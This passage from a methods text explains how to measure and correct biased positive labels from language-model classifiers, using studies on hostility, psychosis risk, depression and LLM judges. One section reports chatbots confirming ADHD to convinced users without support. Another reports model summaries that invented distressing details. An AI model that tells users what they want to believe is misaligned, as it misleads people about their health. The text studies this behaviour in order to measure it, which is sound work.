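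Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used GPT-5.2 with two different prompts to find hostility toward immigrants in the same 25,974 German TikTok comments. With a single broad question, the model labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile. With the second prompt, it answered two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were "yes", and the share fell to 21.8%.

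Using two questions instead of one greatly reduced the over-prediction of hostility but did not eliminate it. The over-prediction ratio was about 1.8 for the single question and 1.3 for the pair. These ratios use a base rate of roughly 17%, estimated by weighting a human-labelled test sample back to the full collection. The raters labelled 21.7% of the sample hostile, and using that unweighted figure would make the two-question version seem almost perfect. But the researchers had enriched the sample, aiming for 40% of it to be comments that the broad question had labelled hostile, compared with 30.2% in the full collection. The raters confirmed about 49% of those labels.

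The raters had also answered the two questions separately, so the second prompt matched the definition behind the reference labels. Some of the improvement may come from that match rather than from splitting the question.

The benefit of asking two questions instead of one depended on the topic. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the share labelled hostile exceeded the raters' share by 29 percentage points with one question and by only 1 point with two. For border control, the excess was 45 points with one question and 49 with two. The open model Qwen3.5 showed the same pattern on that topic, with an excess of 55 points or more. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the models react to border vocabulary combined with a negative tone, whatever the writer's position, but they did not edit the comments to test this.

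### Sorting the false positives by type

False positives can be grouped by topic or by the mistake the model made in reading the text. Identifying the mistake can lead directly to a better instruction.

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation about whether open-source software projects were ready to leave a probationary period. For each of six themes, such as the involvement of a project's mentors, the model decided whether the email used that theme to judge the project. One of the researchers then checked 60 "present" labels per theme. Depending on the theme, between 8% and 53% of them were wrong, although the prompts had done well on an earlier test set. These figures are shares of the positive labels (one minus PPV), not false positive rates as defined above.

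Nearly all the errors fell into two types. In a misinterpretation, the model ignored part of the definition, for example by counting any mention of a mentor as a judgement of the mentor's work. In a "meta-discussion" error, the model counted a debate about whether a criterion should matter as an application of that criterion to the project. Misinterpretation accounted for most of the errors about mentors, while meta-discussion was more common in emails about compliance with policy.

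A trait classifier could make similar mistakes. A letter about a sister's anxiety mentions a symptom without showing that the writer has it, and a post may quote a slur to condemn it. An evaluator who finds many such cases can revise the prompt to distinguish mentioning a trait from showing it, then rerun the test.

Dunivin and colleagues included their two error types in a second prompt. They also gave GPT-4o the email, the definition and the reason for the original label, and told it to withdraw the label only if no valid reason remained. They used this prompt on the four themes with the most errors. The table compares the results before and after.

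| Theme | Wrong "present" labels in the audit | Share labelled present | Reference share | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cultural alignment** | 27% | 16% → 11% | 11% | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| **Mentor engagement** | 53% | 5% → 3% | 4% | 0.53 → 0.78 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| **Policy compliance** | 20% | 33% → 30% | 29% | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| **Technical and market** | 47% | 4% → 3% | 5% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.69 |

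The second pass improved F1 for all four themes, most of all for mentor engagement. However, about a fifth of the mentor engagement labels it removed were correct, and it missed 42% of the false positives for policy compliance.

A second pass over positive labels can only lower the share labelled "present". For the technical theme, that share was already slightly below the reference share, and the second pass lowered it further even as the individual labels became more accurate. The shares for the two rarest themes come from a sample of 150 emails, so one percentage point is only one or two emails.

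The measured gains are probably too high. The researchers wrote the second prompt after studying the audited errors, then used the same audited labels in the final estimates. They also tightened their definition after finding the meta-discussion errors, so they judged the first prompt partly against a rule that only the second contained.

### The blank-text test

A model may favour one answer even when there is no text to classify. The blank-text test estimates this default by keeping the prompt but replacing the text with something that has no content. As Bhatt and Ivanova explain, the usual version uses an empty string, "N/A" and a placeholder for a masked word, then averages the probability that the model assigns to each answer across the three.

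The default can be expressed as a single number:

c = log(probability of "present" / probability of "absent")

If the blank texts give average probabilities of 80% and 20%, c is log 4, or about 1.4. A value of zero means the model has no default, and a negative value means it favours "absent". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes several correction methods that use such a number as a threshold, labelling a real text "present" only if its own log ratio is greater than c. When a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by sending the blank request many times with some randomness switched on and counting the answers.

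A result that favours "present" is more informative than one that favours "absent". A blank text contains no sign of extraversion or hatefulness, so "absent" is a sensible answer and need not indicate a bias.

Supposedly empty texts can also bias a model toward one label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that "N/A" did, and that random English words gave a better estimate of the bias in GPT-J, an early open model. On hate speech, though, the model still favoured the label "hate" after a correction based on random English words. The remedy was to use random words from the texts being classified, which also capture the bias caused by their vocabulary.

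Comparing the different kinds of filler can therefore help separate two causes. If the model tends to answer "present" for random English words, the bias probably comes from the prompt or the model. If it does so only for shuffled words from the collection, the vocabulary is a more likely cause, because shuffling removes most of what the writers meant.

The test works less well when the prompt contains two texts to compare. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model had to decide whether a sentence answered a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model tended to find a match, apparently because the two strings were identical. Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections based on blank texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 7 to 12 points on yes/no questions but lowered it by about 10 to 14 points on questions with four options.

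Defaults also vary with the set-up, so each combination of model, prompt and dataset needs its own test. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated corrections from real questions in one set-up and applied them in another. The correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers to a different model or prompt, and in 22% of transfers to a different dataset. A correction also may not remove all the bias. *Beyond Performance* (2024) studied ten models and 279 tasks and still found substantial label bias after calibration.

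### Experimental evidence and conjecture

An experiment can identify a cause of biased labels if it changes one thing and keeps the model and the texts the same. Several popular explanations have not been tested this way.

| Suspected cause | Evidence | What is uncertain or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no wording moves English answers toward "no"** | Experiment | Texts about people |
| **A political introduction raises false positives** | Experiment | Newer models |
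| **One broad question finds too much hostility** | Experiment | Separate effects of the definition and the number of questions |
| **Offensive words raise false positives** | Comparison of different comments | The same comments with the words removed |
| **Names of groups raise false positives** | Comparison of datasets | The same statements with the names removed |
| **A "not assessable" option prevents false positives** | Conjecture | A run without the option |
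| **A default rule makes models miss hateful posts** | Conjecture | A run without the rule |
| **Safety training makes models over-sensitive** | Conjecture | The same model before and after that training |

Some of the missing experiments would be easy to run. Lenz and colleagues used simulated interviews partly so that they could release them, so other researchers could repeat the ratings without the "not assessable" option. Reclassifying the Bengali posts would require only a prompt without the default rule. Testing the effect of safety training is harder because it requires access to a version of the model that developers rarely publish.

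## Working out what a positive label is worth

A clinician who sees the label "present" on a patient's record needs to know how likely it is to be correct. PPV measures this, as the share of "present" labels that are correct. TPR describes only people who have the trait, and the clinician doesn't yet know whether this patient does. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more clinically relevant than TPR.

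### From counts to a formula

The invented letter classifier, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 40%, had a PPV of 69% when 60 of the 100 writers were agreeable. Suppose it reads letters from 100 people of whom only 10 are agreeable. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly labels 60% of the other 90, or 54 people, as agreeable. Its PPV falls to 9 / 63, or 14%, although its error rates haven't changed.

For a base rate b, the general formula is

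PPV = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

The denominator is the share labelled "present". The same relationship is simpler in odds, the number of people with the trait for each person without it:

odds after a "present" label = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR)

The fraction at the end is the positive likelihood ratio. For the letter classifier it is 90 / 60, or 1.5, so a "present" label raises the odds that the trait is present by half at any base rate. If J is zero, the ratio is 1 and PPV equals the base rate.

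Once a classifier finds most of the positives, any large further gain in PPV has to come from a higher TNR. Raising the letter classifier's TPR from 90% to 100% would increase its likelihood ratio only from 1.5 to 1.7, whereas raising its TNR from 40% to 90% would increase the ratio to 9.

### Eleven models and the risk of psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions. Specialist services look for people at "clinical high risk", who have milder symptoms of this kind, so that they can offer help before a first episode. The assessment can take two hours and requires special training. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested whether language models could do the scoring. (This is a different Zhu from the author of the personality studies.)

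The data were 678 transcripts from 373 participants, each covering the first 30 minutes of an interview. The full interview covers 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and hearing voices. Eleven open-weight models scored the severity and frequency of each symptom from 0 to 6. A person counted as at risk if the scores for any one symptom met the interview's criteria. The reference labels came from the researchers' ratings of the same symptoms, so the models were not penalized for material missing from a transcript.

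The results cover 556 visits. The published rates imply that 349 of these, or 63%, were positive. The table shows six of the models and a program that labels everyone as at risk.

| | TPR | TNR | J | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 93% | 58% | 0.51 | 79% | 0.86 |
| **Qwen3-Next 80B** | 93% | 56% | 0.49 | 78% | 0.85 |
| **Gemma 3n E4B** | 95% | 46% | 0.41 | 75% | 0.84 |
| **Phi-3-medium** | 55% | 74% | 0.29 | 78% | 0.65 |
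| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 100% | 5% | 0.05 | 64% | 0.78 |
| **MedGemma 1.5 4B** | 66% | 34% | 0.00 | 63% | 0.64 |
| **Always "at risk"** | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 63% | 0.77 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall, correctly labelled 326 of the 349 positives but also labelled 87 of the 207 negatives as at risk. Ten of the 11 models had a higher true positive rate than true negative rate. This lean towards positive labels is clearer than in the symptom-rating study by Lenz and colleagues, where GPT-5.1 gave only slightly more "present" ratings than the expert panel.

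Llama 3.2 3B labelled every positive visit as at risk, along with all but 10 of the 207 negative visits. Its F1 was still 0.78, which was higher than Phi-3-medium's and almost the same as that of the program that ignores the transcript. MedGemma 1.5 4B's labels were also uninformative, so its PPV was the same as the base rate.

Phi-3-medium, by contrast, tended to under-predict risk. Its "at risk" labels were almost as reliable as those of Llama 3.3 70B, but it missed 157 positives where the larger model missed 23. PPV does not reflect missed cases, so it should be reported with TPR. Some of Phi-3-medium's misses may be due to missing answers. About 8% of its symptom scores remained unusable after automatic repair, and a missing score can't meet the criteria for risk.

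The rule that one symptom is enough for a positive label may explain much of the low TNR. Healthy volunteers answered questions about 13 symptoms on average, which gave a model 13 chances to make a false positive. If errors on different symptoms were independent, a model with a 4% false positive rate per symptom would mislabel 1 − 0.96¹³, or 41%, of these people.

Two experts in these interviews who worked on the study examined the 15 symptom scores on which the models differed most from the researchers. In eight, the models had scored experiences within the normal range as pathology, such as worry about being bullied as suspiciousness. In four, the person had mentioned a different symptom from the one being scored, and in one the models had misinterpreted the situation. In the remaining two, the experts thought the models' scores were right for the transcript, so the researchers may have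 used information from outside it. These were the most extreme disagreements, so ordinary false positives may have a different mix of causes.

The experts also checked a tenth of the summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to justify its scores. Of those, 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the score. Usually the summary used wording from the scoring guidance to describe a symptom as distressing or disruptive to daily life, when nothing in the transcript supported that.

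### Error rates by group

Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B's error rates across demographic groups for individual symptoms rather than for the final label. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where there is a single comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in TPR | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 18 vs older** | 16 (10 to 23) | 4 (2 to 7) |
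| **Female vs male** | 2 (−6 to 10) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
| **Non-binary vs male** | 10 (−2 to 21) | 6 (−0.5 to 13) |
| **Other ethnic groups vs White** | 1 to 8 | 1 to 2 |

The paper describes most of these disparities as small, but the 16-point difference for under-18s is large. False positive rates differed by 4 points between native and non-native English speakers, and even a few points could matter because the final label combines many symptoms. If the usual rate is around 4% per symptom, an extra 6 points for non-binary participants would more than double it. The 6-point figure is very uncertain, since only about 16 participants were non-binary.

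The differences between research sites were larger. At 58% of sites, TPR differed by more than 10 points from the rate in Melbourne, the largest site. In Hartford it was 38 points lower, with an interval of 11 to 66. Sites recruited and interviewed people differently, and some had few positive cases. A clinic therefore can't assume the average TPR of 93% would apply to its own interviews.

### The same model in other populations

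In the study, 79% of Llama 3.3 70B's "at risk" labels were correct, but 63% of all the visits were positive. The table applies the same TPR and TNR to 10,000 people at lower base rates.

| Base rate | Correctly labelled at risk | Wrongly labelled at risk | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **63%** | 5,884 | 1,554 | 416 | 79% |
| **20%** | 1,868 | 3,360 | 132 | 36% |
| **5%** | 467 | 3,990 | 33 | 10% |
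| **1%** | 93 | 4,158 | 7 | 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, the model would label 43% of people as at risk, and 98% of those labels would be wrong. PPV would reach 50% only if the base rate were at least 31%. To reach a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 5%, the model would need a TNR of about 95% instead of 58%.

Two of these base rates are close to real ones. *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population* (Salazar de Pablo, Woods and colleagues, 2021) combined 35 studies, mostly of adolescents and young adults, and estimated that 19.2% of people in clinical samples met the criteria for high risk, compared with 1.7% in the general population. The model's PPV would be about 35% in the clinical samples and 4% in the general population. The clinical estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 12.9% to 27.7%, which alone would put PPV anywhere between 25% and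 46%.

If everyone labelled at risk had a two-hour specialist assessment, finding one real case would take about 6 hours of assessment at a base rate of 20% and about 91 hours at 1%.

### When the error rates change too

These projections assume that TPR and TNR stay fixed. They do if only the proportion of people with the trait changes, but a new population usually contains different kinds of people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their errors on people near the cut-off. A study that compares severe cases with very healthy people leaves out most of these borderline cases, so both error rates look lower than they would be in ordinary use.

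Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing infected hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. At a base rate of 10%, the PPV is 78% using the study's figures and 50% using the population figures.

Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a test usually has a lower TPR and a higher TNR when it moves to a population where the condition is rarer. For the psychosis-risk model, the direction of these changes is hard to predict. The study excluded healthy volunteers who took psychiatric medication or had a close relative with psychosis, so the remaining volunteers were probably easier to classify correctly as negative than ordinary patients. But there were only about 83 of them, and roughly 200 participants did not meet the criteria in the transcripts, so most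 of the negatives came from the study's own high-risk group. Some of those were probably borderline cases.

The general population also includes borderline cases. In a community sample of young adults, *Prevalence and clinical relevance of interview-assessed psychosis-risk symptoms* found that 14% reported current symptoms of this kind but only 2.4% met any criteria for risk. For each person who met the criteria, nearly five had symptoms but did not meet them. The models tended to score mild symptoms too high, so these people would be likely false positives.

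A better TNR would help, but perhaps not enough. If TPR fell to 80% and TNR rose to 90% in the general population, PPV at a base rate of 1.7% would still be only 12%.

Language models can also do much worse on borderline texts than on clear ones. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety in chronic diseases*, tested five models on 606 messages from patients with diabetes. The positive messages contained words related to depression or anxiety, the negative ones did not, and the set included only messages on which two reviewers agreed. Three of the models had an F1 of at least 0.90, and two had a PPV of 99% or more. The researchers then tested six models on 39 harder messages, in which negative emotion did not necessarily mean depression or anxiety. Four of the six had a PPV between 43% and 58%, and most of those four had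 a TPR above 90%. Part of the fall in PPV may come from a different base rate, but the keywords had also made the original test unusually easy.

Questionnaires have the same problem. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* used two recommended pairs of cut-offs to screen ordinary primary care patients for somatic symptom disorder, a condition involving distressing physical symptoms. One pair identified 9% of them as positive and the other 23%. These results were incompatible with at least one set of published error rates, which came from a setting where the disorder was common.

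### What a user's own conviction does

People who consult a chatbot about a disorder have often already decided they have it. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how this belief affects the chatbot's answers. They wrote 24 scenarios about adults who wondered whether they had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In eight the evidence increasingly supported ADHD, in eight it remained insufficient, and in eight another explanation, such as lack of sleep, became more plausible.

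Each scenario had two versions, which shared an opening message but differed in the four messages that followed. In the evidence version, the user added relevant facts about childhood, impairment or other possible causes. In the conviction version, the user reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online, became more certain and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis. ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao each answered every stage twice, giving 1,440 responses. Two trained raters judged whether each response expressed more certainty than was justified by the evidence.

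| Responses with unsupported certainty | Evidence grows | Conviction grows |
|---|---|---|
| **First message** | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| **Fourth message** | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| **Fifth message** | 11.8% | 38.2% |
| **ChatGPT, all messages** | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| **Gemini, all messages** | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| **Doubao, all messages** | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| **All responses** | 9.6% | 22.2% |

When the facts were insufficient and the user did not push for a diagnosis, the chatbots' typical response remained that there wasn't enough evidence for ADHD. When the user began with the same problem but grew more convinced of the diagnosis, the typical response by the end was that ADHD was likely. The unsupported certainty began to increase before the user asked for confirmation.

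The conviction version contained one piece of evidence, the positive screening test. Qin and colleagues cite a PPV of about 12% to 22% for a common ADHD questionnaire in primary care. A positive result is therefore a reason to consider an assessment, but a chatbot that treated it as a diagnosis would be wrong about four times out of five.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of conviction. By the fifth message, the conviction prompts averaged 106 words and six mentions of "ADHD", compared with 67 words and one mention in the evidence prompts. The raters could also tell which version they were reading. At the fifth message of the conviction version, they counted 48 of 144 responses as confirming ADHD without support, but the rates for handling the request appropriately imply that 120 were acceptable. These results are difficult to reconcile because at least 24 responses must have counted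 as both.

A developer can test a classifier for this problem by running it on the same texts with and without the writer's self-diagnosis. If adding "I'm sure I have ADHD" changes many labels to "present", the labels partly reflect what the writer believes. The classifier's PPV would then depend on how often such writers are right.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A classifier with a low PPV can still be useful, because a missed case can do more harm than a false alarm. Of the people who develop psychosis, specialist services currently identify only 5% to 14% before their first episode, and late identification is associated with worse outcomes. Zhu and colleagues argue that sacrificing specificity for high sensitivity may be acceptable in screening if a clinician then assesses the people flagged, but they acknowledge that false positives do harm and could overburden a service.

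The table of projections gives this argument some support. At a base rate of 20%, the model would clear 4,772 of 10,000 people, and 97% of those decisions would be correct. A clinic could concentrate its assessments on the other 5,228, though it would miss 132 of the 2,000 cases. However, trained research staff conducted the interviews that produced the transcripts, so the model replaced only the scoring. A cheap first screen would need a shorter or automated interview, which the study did not test.

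A service also can't assume that its model will err toward "present". *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used 555 interviews about stressful experiences, with reference labels from structured clinical interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression, at 86%, but a program that always answered "absent" would have reached 85%. For anxiety disorders, GPT-4.1 Mini reached 72%, while such a program would have reached 73%.

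GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations mentioned more symptoms when it missed a case of anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder than when it found one. For anxiety, the explanations for missed cases also mentioned more coping, support and preserved functioning. The researchers suggest that the model discounted symptoms when the person seemed to be managing. But they counted keywords in the explanations, and those counts may include symptoms the model mentioned only to rule them out. The explanations also may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

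The acceptable balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does, which someone has to state. In Lin (2026), *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people by depression almost equally well but flagged very different numbers of them. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on a questionnaire, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one.

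If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of r units, the total loss is the number of false alarms plus r times the number of misses. The table compares the two models with following up nobody and with following up everybody.

| | False alarms | Misses | Cost if r = 2 | Cost if r = 5 | Cost if r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow up nobody** | 0 | 30 | 60 | 150 | 750 |
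| **Use Qwen2.5 7B** | 8 | 14 | **36** | 78 | 358 |
| **Use Mistral 7B** | 51 | 1 | 53 | **56** | 76 |
| **Follow up everybody** | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

Qwen is the best choice if a miss is between about 0.5 and 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and Mistral is the best between 3.3 and 19 times. Above 19 times, following up everybody is better than using either model. Mistral is therefore the better model for a service that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, even though its PPV is only 36%, compared with 67% for Qwen.

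People may find it easier to state a probability than a ratio of costs. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold probability p corresponds to r = (1 − p) / p. The paper uses p to calculate the net benefit of a test on n people:

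net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The option with the highest net benefit is also the one with the lowest total cost in the calculation above.

F1 and Youden's J can't replace this step, because neither takes into account the stated harm of each kind of error. J gives TPR and TNR equal weight, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never appropriate in medicine.

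The people affected will often disagree about r. In hiring, for example, mistakes would harm the applicant and the employer differently. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a range of thresholds. For surgery on ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries chose thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to r from 19 down to 1.5. If one option is best across the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

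The same method shows where the psychosis-risk model might be worth using. At a base rate of 20%, it makes 1.8 false alarms for each case it finds and correctly clears 35 people for each case it misses. Acting on its labels is better than assessing nobody if r is above 1.8, and better than assessing everybody if r is below 35. At a base rate of 1%, r has to be between about 45 and 870 for acting on the labels to be better than both. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (r = 10), the model could be useful in a clinic, but using it to screen the general population would be worse than not screening at all.

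## Correcting totals and individual labels

The invented letter classifier labelled 78 of 100 writers agreeable, but only 60 were agreeable according to the questionnaire. Anyone who knows the classifier's TPR and TNR can calculate the 60 from the 78, but still can't tell which of the 78 labels are wrong. The corrected total is enough for a researcher who wants to know how common a trait is, but not for a clinician who needs the right label for one patient.

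### Recovering the base rate

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the share labelled present. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate turns it into

share labelled present = (1 − TNR) + base rate × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share labelled present + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the letters, this is (0.78 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the method assumes the classifier does better than random guessing, so J has to be above zero.

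Llama 3.1 8B's labels for openness on Essays illustrate both the method and its main weakness. With the simple prompt, Di Cursi and colleagues measured a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 30%, so the model labelled 77.2% of the essays "present". The correction gives (0.772 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.14, or 51%, close to the true share of 52%. The agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because the error rates came from the same essays. In practice they would come from a separate calibration set and would be slightly wrong.

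| TNR used in the correction | Estimated share of open writers |
|---|---|
| **28%** | 43% |
| **30%** | 51% |
| **32%** | 58% |

An error of 2 points in the true-negative rate (TNR) moves the estimate by about 7 points. With all 1,192 negatives in the Essays dataset, the 95% margin on TNR is still 2.6 points, so even a calibration set that large couldn't rule out any row of the table.

The estimate is fragile because J is only 0.14. Llama would label 70% of the writers "present" if none of them were open, and 84% if all of them were. Base rates from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to a range of only 14 points in the share labeled "present". A share outside that range produces an impossible estimate, below zero or above 100%.

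Impossible estimates also occur when the error rates come from a dataset with a different kind of text. On MyPersonality, the same model and prompt labelled 57% of the writers as open. Correcting that figure with the error rates from Essays gives a base rate of −92%, when the true share was 71%. J was 0.14 on both datasets, but the model leaned much more strongly toward "present" on Essays. A similar J is therefore not enough to justify using error rates from another dataset.

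### When counting by hand is better

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the calibration set. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + b² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) / J

where p is the share labelled present among n new texts, b is the corrected base rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negatives and positives in the calibration set. Labelling more new texts with the model shrinks only the first term.

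For Llama on openness, a calibration set of 100 positives and 100 negatives would leave the corrected share uncertain by about 41 points either way, however many new essays the model labelled. Using all 2,462 essays for calibration would reduce the uncertainty to about 12 points. Counting the reference labels in a random sample of 200 new essays would give the share to within 7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected model labels are more precise than such a count, given the same number of reference labels and unlimited model labels. At a base rate of 50%, where the model has the greatest advantage, TPR and TNR must both be at least about 85% if they are equal. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven models tested as judges was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough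 on an easier benchmark.

The correction works well for an accurate classifier. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it had a TPR of 87.1% and a TNR of 96.8%, so J was 0.84. At a base rate of 52%, an error of 2 points in TNR would move the corrected share by about 1 point. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the share labelled similar fell below the false positive rate of 3.2%. They calculated the intervals by resampling the papers and the error rates 10,000 times.

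The same formula can correct under-prediction, but it needs some positive labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of their defects. If such a model flags 10% of cases, the true share is between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact TPR and TNR. In one batch, the paper's model flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct.

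### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need TPR or TNR. The evaluator takes a random sample of the collection, obtains reference labels for it and measures how far the model's total is from the correct one. Subtracting that difference from the model's total for the rest of the collection gives the estimate:

base rate = share labelled present − (share labelled present in the sample − reference share in the sample)

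On the 100 letters, the model's rate is too high by 78 − 60 = 18 percentage points. If those letters are a random sample of a larger collection, subtracting 18 points from the model's rate on the remaining letters gives an estimate of the true rate there. For example, if the model labels 78% of them agreeable, the estimate is 60%.

Subtracting the excess fails if the trait's frequency differs between the sample and the collection. In a collection where 10% of writers are agreeable, the letter classifier would label 63% of writers agreeable. Subtracting the 18-point excess measured in the sample would give 45%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.63 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.30 = 10%. The formula uses TPR and TNR, which can stay the same when the base rate changes.

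A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate depends on the model:

base rate = reference share in the sample + λ × (share labelled present in the collection − share labelled present in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the reference labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this λ approaches zero as J does, so a useless classifier does little harm to the estimate. It also shows that if the calibration set comes from a population with a different base rate, only λ = 1/J removes the bias, and this choice gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

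The 2026 papers recommend different methods because they assume different calibration sets. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a calibration set collected once and reused on data with other base rates. In their simulation, the true share was 50% and the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two shares differed.

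In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the calibration set is a random sample of the collection. They prove that prediction-powered estimates then vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates for any imperfect classifier. In simulations with a TPR and TNR of 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

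They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's share of the votes were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the usual formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone. PPI++ avoided the damage that weak judges, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, did to the Rogan–Gladen intervals, but the judges' labels seem to have added almost nothing.

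The same would be true of Llama's openness labels, which correlate with the reference labels at only about 0.17. By Chen and colleagues' variance formula, adding unlimited model labels to 200 reference labels would help about as much as adding six more reference labels. PPI++ is the better choice for a random sample from the target collection, and Rogan–Gladen is better if the base rate has changed but the error rates have not. With a J this low, though, counting reference labels is best.

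### Fourteen models judging programming feedback

A developer could also try to cancel the bias by having several models vote. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* on feedback about computer programs. That task has the same structure as classifying traits, with "valid" feedback as the positive class, but the results don't show how well voting works for traits of people.

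The feedback was on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models each commented on every program, then judged all the comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those models took about 200 hours. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across models.

Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, at 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, at 83.8%. Jain and colleagues call the combination of high TPR and low TNR "agreeableness bias", which is unrelated to the Big Five trait. Because "valid" is both the positive answer and the flattering one, the study can't separate presence bias from desirability bias.

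The table shows each method's largest error, in percentage points, in estimating the share of valid comments from the six models. The last two rows instead show the average of the largest errors across different calibration sets.

| Method | Error in the estimated share |
|---|---|
| **Worst single judge** | 17.6 |
| **Majority vote, original data** | 14.8 |
| **Majority vote, after repair of missing answers** | 4.8 |
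| **Veto by four judges, after repair** | 2.8 |
| **Regression without human labels** | 15.8 |
| **Regression with five labelled sets** | 1.2 |

Despite the general bias toward "valid", the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge put the valid share for Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, compared with the experts' 92.8%. Missing answers also caused much of the problem with majority voting. About 9.7% of the judgements had no usable label, and matching misquoted comments and inconsistent labels reduced this to 3.5%.

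Even after the repair, majority voting was no better than guessing "91% valid" for all six models, which would have given a largest error of 4.5 points. The vote had a TNR of 19.2%, because a majority can't correct an error that most of the judges make. The judges also often missed the same invalid comments. If judges with a TNR of 25% made independent errors, all fourteen would miss an invalid comment about 2% of the time, but more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all fourteen.

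The veto rule rejected a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges called it invalid. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and kept the true positive rate at 95.5%. Choosing the threshold of four required human labels, so the method still needs calibration.

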